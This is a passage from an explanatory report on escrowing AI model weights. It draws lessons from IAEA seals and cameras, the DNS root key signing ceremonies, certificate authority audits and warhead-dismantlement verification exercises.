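Inspectors have to examine the enclosure and the wire as well as the seal, because an intact seal on the door of a safe is worthless if someone has cut through the back. For important containers, the agency scans the surface with a laser and later compares its cracks, pits and dents with the first scan. The agency relies on the host's guards to keep intruders out, just as an escrow would rely on each holder's safe.

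### Cameras that sign their pictures

Cameras record activity that seals can't detect, such as a crane moving across a storage hall. The agency's cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on how fast someone could remove the material. Stills use less battery power than continuous film and are easier to review.

Under the IAEA handbook's rule, a camera should take at least two pictures of any item while it is being moved, so that inspectors can see which way it went. If moving a storage container takes an hour, a picture every ten minutes is ample. An assistant in a sealing session could swap two storage drives in ten seconds, so a camera watching the table would have to take about one picture a second. That is the fastest rate the handbook gives for the current generation of cameras.

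The host controls the building, the power supply and often the cable that carries the pictures, so the camera itself has to protect its pictures from tampering. Its sensor, electronics and cryptographic keys are inside a sealed core, and any attempt to open the core triggers its tamper protection. The camera authenticates each picture before it leaves the core, so verification fails if someone later changes the picture. The camera can also encrypt the pictures to keep eavesdroppers from learning what the facility is doing.

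The current cameras use public-key cryptography to authenticate their pictures. According to the handbook, this lets the IAEA share cameras with states and other inspectorates without extra security measures. If an escrow used such cameras, the developer and every beneficiary could check the pictures without being able to forge them.

A valid signature shows which camera took a picture, but not whether the scene in front of the lens was genuine. An accidental loss of lighting can also leave the camera taking authentic but dark pictures, so the agency installs battery-powered lamps at some sites. Many cameras send data to Vienna every night, including reports on their own condition, so technicians may learn of a fault the next day rather than at the next inspection.

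Someone still has to review the images. If each of 1,400 cameras took one every ten minutes, the agency would receive about 200,000 a day. Software picks out images in which something has moved, and by mid-2025 the agency had authorised a deep-learning system for this task at seven facilities in Canada.

The developer wouldn't allow cameras near the screens during a sealing session, so cameras would be most useful outside the enclosure and in the room where the machines are kept overnight after inspection.

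### Loading spent fuel into dry storage

The closest nuclear counterpart to a sealing session is the loading of spent reactor fuel into dry storage. The fuel first cools for several years in a pond, where inspectors can see and measure it. The operator then moves it into a cask or silo, a thick steel or concrete container that may stay closed for decades. Checking the fuel later would mean opening the container behind heavy shielding, which is expensive and exposes workers to radiation. Inspectors therefore have to verify the fuel before the container is closed.

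Details vary between facilities, but the descriptions by Fournier and the IAEA suggest roughly this sequence:

1. **Verification in the pond.** Inspectors compare the numbers on the fuel with the operator's list, using an underwater camera if necessary. They also look for the faint blue light, called Cherenkov radiation, that spent fuel produces in water. The IAEA recently authorised a floating robot that can tell from this light whether part of the fuel is missing.
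2. **Observation of the loading.** Inspectors or cameras watch as the operator lifts the fuel into a transport cask.
3. **Immediate sealing.** The cask gets its seal as soon as it is closed, before anyone moves it out of view.
4. **Monitoring on the way.** A battery-powered neutron detector on the cask records the radiation during the journey, which is normally a few kilometres. A change in the reading would suggest that someone had altered the contents.
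5. **Monitoring on arrival.** If the operator transfers the fuel into a silo, gamma detectors record the fuel going in while cameras film the transfer.
6. **Long-term protection.** Inspectors seal the silo or storage cask and add a second measure. They may scan the weld around the lid with a laser, so that they can tell later whether anyone has cut it and welded it again.

The agency calls the last step dual containment and surveillance. Two measures guard each way of getting at the fuel, and they must not share a weakness. A seal and a camera qualify, but two seals of the same model don't, because whatever defeats one will probably defeat the other. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the agency approved this kind of approach for a dry store in Brazil.

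A second measure on each container makes secret access harder and reduces the number of containers that inspectors have to open because of ordinary failures. Suppose each measure has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, through corrosion, a dead battery or a forklift accident. In a store of 1,000 casks with one measure each, the contents of about 20 casks would come into doubt each year. With two independent measures on each cask, this would happen to about one cask every two and a half years.

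In a sealing session, testing the model corresponds to checking the fuel in the pond, and encrypting the weights corresponds to closing the cask lid. The session has the advantage that participants check the result with a trial decryption before they leave, whereas no one unloads a cask to check that it was loaded correctly.

Using two independent measures suits the key shares best. A holder could put the share in a container with a passive seal, then lock the container in a safe with an electronic seal from another supplier. The electronic seal's log would show when someone had opened the safe, and the passive seal would still work if the electronic seal's battery died.

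### The identical container

Sealing is most vulnerable during any gap between verification and attaching the seal. Suppose inspectors have checked the fuel and watched the operator load it into a cask, but the lights fail for an hour before anyone attaches a seal. Someone could swap in an identical cask full of dummy fuel, which the inspectors would then seal. Every later check would correctly find the seal intact, without revealing that it was on the wrong cask.

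Casks of one model look alike, and painted serial numbers are easy to copy. The IAEA's first defence against substitution is to leave no gap in monitoring, so it seals casks at once and uses overlapping cameras and radiation detectors. Its second is to identify each container by a feature that nobody can reproduce. For cylinders of uranium gas, it has a laser system that reads microscopic irregularities in the metal surface. According to the IAEA handbook, this can preserve continuity of knowledge between when inspectors choose a cylinder and when they measure it. If an operator substituted another cylinder in between, its surface would not match.

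Storage drives are even easier to swap than cylinders, because thousands of identical ones are made and each fits in a pocket. A hash of the weights would reveal a swap made between testing and encryption, provided the witnesses trust the machines that compute it. Unlike the laser, which identifies only the cylinder, the hash identifies the contents.

The encrypting machines have no such fingerprint, so the witnesses would need to seal each case, photograph its scratches up close and watch the room. They should do this as soon as the inspection ends, before anyone moves a machine.

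### How far the seals can be trusted

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025, by which it means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. This is impressive for equipment that works unattended in harsh conditions, including at sites in Ukraine that inspectors have had trouble reaching. But the figure only measures breakdowns, so a seal that someone had opened and restored without a trace would count as a success.

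The IAEA has an independent body check every type of seal for weaknesses to tampering before using it widely. The IAEA handbook gives no results from these assessments, presumably because they would help an attacker. The best-known public findings come from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where a team under Roger Johnston tested many kinds of commercial and government seals from the 1990s onwards. The team defeated every kind it studied, mostly quickly and with simple tools, and the more expensive seals weren't reliably better. It also found that inspectors could catch many of the attacks if they knew what to look for.

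These tests suggest that a beneficiary shouldn't buy a seal from a catalogue and treat its intact appearance as proof that nobody has opened it. The training of the person who checks the seal matters about as much as the seal. The tests don't give a failure rate for the seals the IAEA uses now.

The agency has responded to the limits of its seals mainly by replacing them and by not relying on one alone. In 2011 it was developing a laser reader for the metal cap, to make counterfeiting harder and reduce comparison mistakes, and a probe to detect damage to the wire. It then designed the field-verifiable seal. Its first electronic seal, from the late 1970s, was replaced by the more secure EOSS, which is now being replaced too. The parties to a ten-year escrow should expect to replace its seals at least once, with both sides present, because a design that was secure in 2026 may not be in 2036.

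The parties would also have to decide who supplies the seals. The IAEA issues its own and keeps the reference records in Vienna, out of the host's reach. If the developer bought the seals for a session, it could keep duplicates. Each side could instead attach its own seal to every important item and keep its own photographs. Neither side could then open an item secretly without defeating a seal whose records the other held.

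### What happens when a seal is broken

Inspectors treat a broken seal as a reason to investigate, not as proof of theft. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment as a possible "anomaly", an unusual condition that might result from diversion or might prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. Inspectors measure the material again if they can. If all of it is there, they attach a new seal and the matter may end.

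Ciphertext is even easier to re-verify than uranium after a seal is broken. Even the best laboratory can't rule out the loss of a few grams from a large stock of uranium, but a beneficiary that finds the bag around its drive torn open can hash the drive and learn within an hour whether the ciphertext has changed.

Inspectors cannot detect the copying of key shares or plaintext weights by measuring them again, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The agency's balance of opening stock, arrivals, departures and closing stock would show nothing missing. The broken seal may be the only evidence that anyone was there, and no later check can show whether the intruder made a copy.

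The parties therefore have to assume the worst, but if the intruder reached only one or two of the shares, they can still repair the damage. In the example with five shares and a threshold of three, the shares are points on the curve f(x) = K + ax + bx². The holders can choose a second curve that passes through zero,

g(x) = cx + dx²

and each holder i replaces the share f(i) with f(i) + g(i). The new shares still give K at x = 0, because g(0) = 0. The stolen shares lie on the old curve and don't combine with the new ones. The holders must destroy their old shares, and the thief must not learn g. Each holder can contribute a random part of g, so that no one person or machine has to choose it.

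Cryptographers have long known how to renew shares in this way. In escrow, the interval between checks matters a great deal. If three holders examine their seals only once a year, a thief may have months to collect three shares, after which renewing them is pointless. Electronic seals that report every night would give the holders a much better chance of acting after the first theft.

### The copies that no seal covers

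The IAEA has to determine whether the nuclear material a state declared is still in peaceful use, and whether the state has any material it didn't declare. Seals and cameras help only with the first question. For the second, the agency needs wider access, satellite images and samples of dust that may contain traces of uranium or plutonium.

The second question, whether a state has undeclared material or activities, is much harder. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) noted that the agency had concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 63 states that had granted the same wider access, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. Without the host's cooperation, the agency may be unable to answer even the first question, about declared material. For 2025, it could draw no conclusion about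 material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities.

The same two questions arise with a deposited model. Seals, hashes and logs can show that the deposit is still the one the witnesses saw. The question of whether another copy of the weights exists corresponds to that of undeclared nuclear material, but few tools exist for answering it. Enriching uranium requires a factory, and even a clean one leaves particles that a laboratory can find. Someone with a drive can copy a 2 TB file in less than an hour without leaving a comparable physical trace.

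An intact seal can show that nobody opened a machine during a particular period, but not that nobody copied the weights through a hidden transmitter, on an earlier day or from another server. This limit matters little to the beneficiary, which knows that the developer has other copies and mainly wants its own to be genuine. The developer has more to lose. If a rival starts running the model in 2029, the seals may help rule out the deposit as the source, but they cannot prove that no other copy existed.

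### What nuclear practice can show about AI weights

The IAEA's record is good evidence that witnessed sealing is organisationally feasible. For decades, states that guard their nuclear plants closely have let foreign inspectors attach seals and cameras inside them. A few dozen inspectors in the field at any time, with equipment that rarely breaks down, are enough to track items at more than a thousand locations. The record also supports particular practices, such as checking the contents before they become inaccessible and sealing them without delay.

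The agency's annual seal figures are weak evidence of how often cheating would succeed, because the agency can count the seals it has checked but not the tampering it has missed. The figures would look much the same whether no one had ever tried to defeat a seal or several states had succeeded without being caught.

The agency also has advantages that an escrow would lack. Its inspectors have a legal right to return, backed by a treaty and by a board to which they can report a state. Its permanent staff issue seals, review camera images and follow up anomalies. A developer and a few beneficiaries would have to establish similar powers and staffing by contract, or persuade an existing body to take on the work. Otherwise, a witness who found a broken seal years later might have nobody to report it to.

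## Witnessed key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet names, has been responsible since 2010 for guarding a secret number on behalf of everyone who uses the internet. Outsiders watch whenever anyone uses that number.

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and its root key signs the list of keys that authenticate the root zone, the top level of the system. Wijayatunga (2026) points out in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the root is the only zone without a parent to authenticate its key, so strangers have to trust the root key directly, although they never see its secret half.

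ICANN at first operated the root key itself. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), founded in 2016, now operates it. PTI runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) and usually holds four key ceremonies a year, at sites in Virginia and California. It keeps the secret key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that create and use keys without exposing them.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the current rules for the key signing key (KSK). The staffing figures and detailed steps come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a March 2024 revision of the procedure, from when PTI was preparing for new hardware, so some details may have changed.

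### Who holds what

| Role | Number | What the person does or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | at least 2 per site | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key that fits every deposit box |
| Safe controller | 2 per safe | Knows the combination of one safe, never both |
| Internal witness | at least 2 per site | Works for the operator and attests that the ceremony followed the procedure |
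| External witness | no fixed number | Has no ties to PTI or ICANN and attests to the same thing |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site | Holds the key to one deposit box |
| Recovery share holder | 7 in total | Holds one share of the key that protects the backups |

The equipment safe contains the modules. The credentials safe contains a deposit box for each crypto officer, which holds the officer's smartcard in a tamper-evident bag. A box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key. Three of the site's seven officers must insert their cards to activate a module, and three must stay in the room while it is on. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room. A signing ceremony needs at least nine people, including a technician.

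The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community. They must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the US company that maintains the root zone. No contract obliges them to attend. Only three of the seven officers are needed, which leaves plenty of room for absences. If each officer independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies.

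The officers have less power than this arrangement suggests. The 2022 procedure includes a script for forcing a deposit box open when an officer's key is unavailable. The policy, which is public, also sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344. Staff who drilled into three boxes would therefore probably have all they needed to activate a module. The officers would learn of it from the damaged boxes and the logs, so their keys, like the IAEA's seals, serve more to reveal unauthorized access than to prevent it.

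That would not be enough for an escrow, where the holders must be able to prevent an early opening. They need to take their key shares with them, as they would after the sealing session described earlier.

The root system also has shares of this kind for emergencies. PTI encrypts its backups of the root key under a master key and splits the master key so that any five of seven shares can rebuild it. The holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and must prove once a year that they still have them. A thief who collected five shares would still need an encrypted backup from one of PTI's safes.

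An escrow could copy this by encrypting the model's key under a second key, splitting the second key among the holders, and locking the encrypted model key in a vault. This would protect the developer against holders who conspired, but the beneficiaries would depend on whoever controlled the vault.

### A ceremony from start to finish

Verisign prepares a file of the keys that need signatures for the next quarter, a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The ceremony then runs roughly as follows:

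1. The safe controllers open the safes. Participants take out the equipment and smartcards and check the serial numbers on the bags against the record.
2. Staff start a laptop from a copy of the public operating system, after comparing its hash with the published one.
3. Three crypto officers insert their cards to activate the module.
4. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash of the file, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Alternatively, the software checks that the file follows from the previous one.
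5. The module signs a set of keys for each of nine periods of about ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap.
6. Staff deactivate the module. All equipment and cards go into signed and sealed bags and back into the safes before anyone may leave.

Witnesses follow a printed script, and PTI later publishes a copy with handwritten notes of what happened. If something goes wrong, the administrator consults the internal witness before deciding what to do, and PTI handles the event as an incident.

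IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) covers a ceremony in Virginia on 30 April, planned to last four and a half hours. PTI broadcast it live and has published the footage from three audit cameras, the script before and after annotation, the logs of the laptop and the module, and certificates for the destruction of two old modules. The public record also includes films of two smaller ceremonies the day before, in which staff serviced the safes. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* adds that independent auditors report on PTI's controls.

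PTI can publish so much because the secret never leaves the module in readable form and therefore can't appear on film. Beneficiaries could use this example to argue for filming the table and the drives during a sealing session, though a developer would probably still refuse to broadcast the session.

### Software that anyone can rebuild

PTI publishes the laptop's operating system as a 614-megabyte file, along with its hash. The materials for the April ceremony include the same version as the February materials in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

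The hash lets a witness confirm that the laptop starts from the published file, but not that the file is free of hidden code. Programmers write software as readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions that people can hardly read. Two people who compile the same source code often get different files, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or process the parts in a different order. A witness who compiled the source code and got a different hash from PTI's couldn't tell whether the cause was a timestamp or hidden code.

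A reproducible build removes these differences. The publisher fixes the compiler version, the dates and the order of the parts, so that everyone who follows the build instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. PTI designed its ceremony system to be reproducible, so anyone can read the source code, compile it and compare the hash with the one on the ceremony's web page. If PTI hid something in the published file, a single person making this check could expose it.

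A reproducible build can still contain hidden code if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, although people can guard against this by starting from different compilers. It also doesn't verify the laptop's chips or the module that holds the key. The module's internal software is not public, so participants rely on its maker and on a laboratory's certificate. The policy accepts modules certified at level 4 under an older US government standard or level 3 under the current one.

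In a sealing session, beneficiaries who compiled the encryption program themselves could confirm its hash only if the build was reproducible. The developer should not object to that, because the program contains no secrets about the model. Hardware certification would reassure the beneficiaries less than it reassures PTI's witnesses, because a developer or its government has more reason to tamper with a machine.

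### Carrying a new key to the other site

When PTI needs a new root key, a module generates it during a ceremony, and staff announce the key's hash to the witnesses. Anyone who wrote the hash down can later confirm that the public key on PTI's website is the one from the ceremony. After announcing the hash, staff make two encrypted backups for each site. They load the key from a backup into the other modules in the building, which also tests the backup.

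Couriers carry the backups to the other site in signed and sealed bags. The couriers must be PTI personnel in trusted roles, and they should not travel as a group. They all initial each package and check the bags on arrival. If temporary shares of the master key must also be transported, PTI divides them among several people so that no courier can rebuild the key alone. The new key must not enter service until every copy is safely stored at its destination.

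If PTI loses the chain of custody for any copy of the key in transit, then under the policy the key "MUST be considered compromised and MUST NOT enter an Operational State". This applies even without proof that a thief opened the bag. PTI can establish whether the custody record is complete, but an investigation could rarely settle whether someone had copied the key.

PTI can follow this rule because nothing depends on the key yet. If a courier loses a bag, PTI has to hold another ceremony, but internet users don't notice. Replacing a key that is already in service takes years.

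An escrow could gain the same freedom by sending out the key shares before the ciphertext. The ciphertext drives would stay in a vault under both sides' seals until every holder had confirmed that their share had arrived with its custody intact. If a share went astray, the parties would destroy the drives and encrypt the model again under a new key. If the beneficiaries already had the drives, the developer could never be sure that every copy of the old ciphertext was gone.

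Repeating the session would expose the weights to theft a second time. If only one or two shares in a three-of-five scheme are missing, renewing the shares as described earlier is probably better.

### Failures and recoveries

In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in California could not open one of the safes because its lock had failed. They postponed the ceremony from 12 February, and a locksmith drilled the safe open. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates the ceremony to 16 February. The signatures were for the quarter that began on 1 April, so PTI still had more than six weeks before it needed them.

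The 2022 procedure has a script for this kind of failure. An administrator and an internal witness must be present while someone forces the safe open, and participants then check the contents, sign the log and repair or replace the lock. An escrow would need a similar script for each holder's safe, because without one, a jammed safe that its holder had drilled open would look the same as one that a thief had broken into.

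The pandemic that followed was harder to deal with because it affected all the crypto officers at once. The estimate of one failure in 5,700 ceremonies applies only if officers' absences are independent, which they are not when borders close. PTI reduced the number of ceremonies by signing further ahead. It signed keys for three quarters instead of one in April 2020 and again in February 2021. The next ceremony was in October 2021.

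ICANN says the pandemic temporarily forced remote-only attendance. Crypto officers sent their box keys to PTI and watched online as staff opened the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now provides for officers to send keys in advance, with tamper-evident packaging, couriers and signed statements to preserve the chain of custody.

Signing ahead also creates a risk that someone could steal the stored signatures and publish them early. The policy therefore requires PTI to keep them in secure storage until all of them are within 180 days of expiring.

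An escrow's holders may also have to act when travel is impossible, since a crisis that makes a beneficiary open the deposit could easily close borders. They could hardly mail their shares to one place, as the officers mailed their keys, because whoever received three shares would have the model's key, whereas a box key is useless outside PTI's vault. The parties could reduce the problem by choosing enough holders within reach of one another, but holders in one region are more exposed to pressure from the same government.

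The pandemic also delayed PTI's plan to replace the root key. PTI generated a successor, KSK-2023, on 27 April 2023 and loaded it at the other site in July, but never used it. According to a timeline in slides on nog.fi, PTI abandoned the key because its modules had reached the end of their life. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, explains that the manufacturer was ending support for the model, KeyperPLUS. PTI switched to modules from Thales and generated KSK-2024 in them on 26 April 2024.

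The backups of KSK-2023 were presumably intact, but PTI's two types of module protect and copy keys differently, and ICANN describes a new key as a necessary part of the upgrade. Replacing the key to a sealed model is harder, because the developer would have to encrypt the weights again. The parties should therefore record the key shares in a simple, documented format, on paper as well as on a card, so that they don't need one manufacturer's device to read them.

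IANA's list of ceremonies gives an idea of how often an escrow's equipment and people would change. One module entered service in Virginia in May 2019 and was sent for destruction in April 2026, almost seven years later. Between May 2022 and November 2025, PTI made 14 replacements among the 21 positions for crypto officers and recovery share holders, perhaps partly because of a pandemic backlog. A ten-year deposit would probably need new devices and replacements for many of its original holders.

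### Replacing the key in October 2026

PTI had changed the root key only once before, on 11 October 2018. Distributing a new key is harder than generating one, because many computers around the world check DNS signatures and each needs a copy of the new public key before PTI starts signing with it. PTI published KSK-2024 on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the change. Computers that update their keys automatically must keep receiving a new key for 30 days before they trust it. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of those that report their status had accepted KSK-2024, according to ICANN.

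At the February and April 2026 ceremonies, PTI also prepared for failure by producing alternative sets of signatures that would have let it delay the replacement or go back a step. Under the 2022 procedure, PTI can postpone or reverse any stage until it revokes the old key.

The change took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption. It mentions an administrator who reported undelivered email on servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and an owner of an ASUS router that had only the old key.

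Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested an ASUS router with the manufacturer's latest software, dated 31 August 2026. The router could find Reddit's main site but rejected the addresses of Reddit's image servers because it still trusted only the old key. Volunteers who maintain alternative software for ASUS routers had added the new key in February.

PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April. In 2027 it will also generate a key for a different signature method. Domain Brief reports that the current method, RSA, is due to go out of use in 2029. In its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), ICANN expects the transition to take about three years.

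The known failures in October came from outdated copies of the public key, not from the secret key or its custody. In an escrow, the corresponding public information is the signed list of hashes and the keys for checking the witnesses' signatures. A beneficiary has to keep these readable as its staff and computer systems change, and a ministry could easily neglect such dull work for ten years.

### The auditor's role at certificate authorities

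Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Each authority has its own root key, and a thief who obtained one could impersonate almost any site. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers, requires an authority to generate a root key according to a script. A qualified auditor must witness the event or have a video of the whole process to review, and must then report on whether the authority followed the script.

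This is much less open than PTI's practice. The public gets an auditor's opinion instead of a broadcast, and the authority chooses and pays the auditor. But browser makers can enforce the rule by removing an authority from their products, which usually ends its business.

An escrow might well use an auditor in this way. A developer that refused to admit officials from eight governments might accept one firm, and having fewer people in the room would lower the risk of theft. The beneficiaries would have to choose the firm together, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

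An audit of a key's creation gives little assurance about how the key is used later. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, collapsed in 2011 after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates for Google and many other sites.

### Differences from a deposited model

Any random number of the right kind can serve as the root key, so witnesses at a ceremony don't need to rule out a decoy. Escrowed weights, however, must be those of a particular model, and PTI's practice doesn't help establish that they are. PTI's record is relevant to the later steps, in which people follow a script to use equipment, divide a key and guard the pieces.

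Computers all over the world also test the root key every day by checking its signatures against the public key, and a faulty signature would cause failures within days. A sealed model, by contrast, might sit unused for ten years, and no one would notice a mistake in its key shares until someone tried to open it.

PTI's recovery shares are much more like an escrow, because their holders may never need them. The published agendas of ceremonies since late 2012 include no emergency recovery of the master key, so the record contains little evidence of how well dormant shares work. The yearly proof of possession shows that a holder still has the card, but not that the card can still be read. PTI issued the holders new cards in April 2024.

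An escrow could partly make up for this with a practice deposit. During the session, the parties would also encrypt a harmless file under a separate key and split that key among the same holders, on the same kind of card. Once a year, three of the holders would meet to open the file. This would test the cards, the software and the holders' willingness to travel, without putting the model's key at risk. It would not test the real shares, which each holder would still have to check in private against the recorded hash.

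PTI has little motive to cheat, because it gains nothing from a defective key and could lose its role by misusing a sound one. Its witnesses therefore look mainly for mistakes and for theft by insiders. An AI developer, by contrast, might want to keep its best model out of foreign hands while collecting whatever the beneficiaries offered in return, and its government might order it to do so. Safe controllers and internal witnesses employed by the developer would offer little protection against a deception it had planned.

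The location of the equipment also matters more for an escrow than for the root zone. PTI's modules and smartcards are all at its two sites in the United States, so a US authority could seize them whatever the nationality of the crypto officers. Internet users have accepted this since 2010, and in an emergency operators elsewhere could agree to trust a different root key. An escrow beneficiary would have no substitute for a sealed model if the vault holding it were seized.

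## Warhead verification exercises and secret contents

Unlike witnesses at a root key ceremony, inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have to rule out a decoy. The host declares that a closed container holds a warhead, and the inspectors have to check this without learning how the warhead works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others build nuclear weapons, so the host often couldn't let the inspectors look inside even if it wanted to.

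A state could put a dummy warhead in the container, let inspectors watch workers dismantle it, and keep the real one. Similarly, an AI developer could invite witnesses to the sealing of decoy weights. No treaty has yet required states to dismantle warheads in front of inspectors, so the evidence comes from prototypes and from exercises with stand-in bombs. Because none of the exercises involved AI weights, any lessons for sealing them are inferences.

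### Showing inspectors only a pass or a fail

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while its properties were still secret. They considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, according to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) by Thomas Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project.

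Their solution was an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret item and shows inspectors only a pass or fail result. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The equipment measures gamma rays from the container to answer the first two questions, because each form of plutonium emits rays with characteristic energies. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties classified plutonium as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. To answer the third question, the equipment also counts neutrons. The prototype, a large box called AVNG, showed a green light for yes and a red light for no, and disabled itself if anyone opened it.

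Inspectors can learn a secret from a single yes-or-no light if they are free to change the question. Suppose a container holds between 0 and 10 kg of plutonium, and the light shows whether the mass meets a minimum that the inspectors can reset after each answer. By halving the range each time, they would know the mass to within about 10 grams after ten answers. The parties therefore have to fix the minimum beforehand. Likewise, if a developer lets an isolated computer report whether a secret model passes a test, the parties have to fix the test beforehand.

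The three questions also leave room for fraud, because any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it came from a warhead. The parties knew this and considered trying to confirm that items were real warheads, but decided that this would raise far greater security concerns. Good performance on new problems would give the beneficiary similarly limited assurance about a deposited file.

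Under the plan, sealed containers would go to a plant that turned the plutonium into an unclassified form. Monitors around the plant would let in only declared containers and other materials needed for the fuel. Inspectors would check the tags and seals on arrival and measure the fissile material that came out. Once a year they would go inside to check that no warhead parts had piled up and nobody had built a secret entrance or exit. The parties informally treated the loss of about 1 per cent of the stock as strategically important. An escrow has no such margin for loss, because the beneficiary may have only one deposit.

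Political support faded under Presidents Bush and Putin, and the initiative ended in 2002, so no inspector ever judged a real container under the plan. American and Russian laboratories kept working on the prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, according to Mayhew.

### Certifying and authenticating the equipment

Both the host and the inspectors have to approve an information barrier. The host certifies it by checking that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors authenticate it by checking that it measures accurately and that nobody has rigged it. These checks conflict because each side wants to examine the equipment in private and neither wants the other to touch it afterwards.

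Mayhew explains that if the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would test it using undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have to make sure that the host hadn't altered it. The host might also reject the equipment without explanation, or never return it. If the host built the equipment, the agency couldn't use its normal checks. In 2001 Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they finished.

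Britain and Norway started a similar joint design in 2007. Each built a copy of an information barrier from ordinary electronic parts in removable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and can then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they may be able to examine every module except the one that processed the data, according to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010). That module is also the one most worth rigging. A developer would likewise object to handing over the machine that had held the model's key.

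The two countries later wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tried the device on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls the device a research tool, and describes authenticating equipment and then guarding it as elaborate and time-consuming.

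In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University presented an information barrier with electronics meant to be simple enough to trust. It was built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. The chip's designers had no reason to hide a back door in it for warhead inspections, and experts can study the whole circuit. The parties would still have to check that a particular chip was a genuine 6502.

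Such a processor is far too slow to encrypt a model. If it encrypted two kilobytes a second, which is a guess, 2 TB would take about 30 years. But it could split the 32-byte key and test the shares, so the parties could inspect the machine used for at least that step.

Nobody has an accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness, and Cankaya doubts that full assurance against tampering will come soon, if ever. The best answers available after decades of work on warhead verification are joint design, simple parts and spare units for examination, and the parties to a sealing session should not expect to find better ones.

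### Dismantling an imaginary bomb in Norway

In June 2009 a British team spent several days in Norway inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear bomb. The countries swapped roles to avoid exposing real secrets. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state that had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that had come to verify the dismantling of one. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

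Torland controlled almost everything that happened in the secure area. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, passed a metal-detector search and were escorted. They wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read afterwards. Torland supplied all the equipment, and its staff attached the seals and took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

The inspectors did add their own mark to each seal shortly before use, using adhesive they had mixed with glitter. They photographed the random pattern and later compared old and new photographs by flicking between them on their own computers, in an office outside the secure area. If Torland had swapped a seal, the pattern would have changed. Witnesses at a sealing session could mark the developer's evidence bags in the same way at almost no cost.

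Before the work began, the inspectors swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material and had the inside of the building sealed. They then monitored everyone and everything entering or leaving, except sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. After each stage of dismantling, the information barrier had to show green for the container that supposedly held the bomb's core, and ordinary detectors had to find nothing in the others. The exercise assumed there were security cameras but did not use real ones.

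The custody measures had several weak points:

- Some seals began to peel off the painted walls.
- The inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.
- Covers over sensitive tools could have hidden a shielded container.
- At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, so some of them had a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

Luvania nevertheless reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process with an unbroken chain of custody. The information barrier had worked all four times, but neither its green lights nor the bomb's paperwork could prove that the object had originally been an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. In weight escrow, the corresponding premise is that the input file holds the promised model.

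### What a cautious host does to confidence

The two countries reversed their roles in December 2010, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The Norwegian inspectors got no plans of the building and no description of how the container was made, and the hosts described the building's purpose ambiguously. Rules on explosives and fire left the inspectors less time and made it harder for them to talk to one another.

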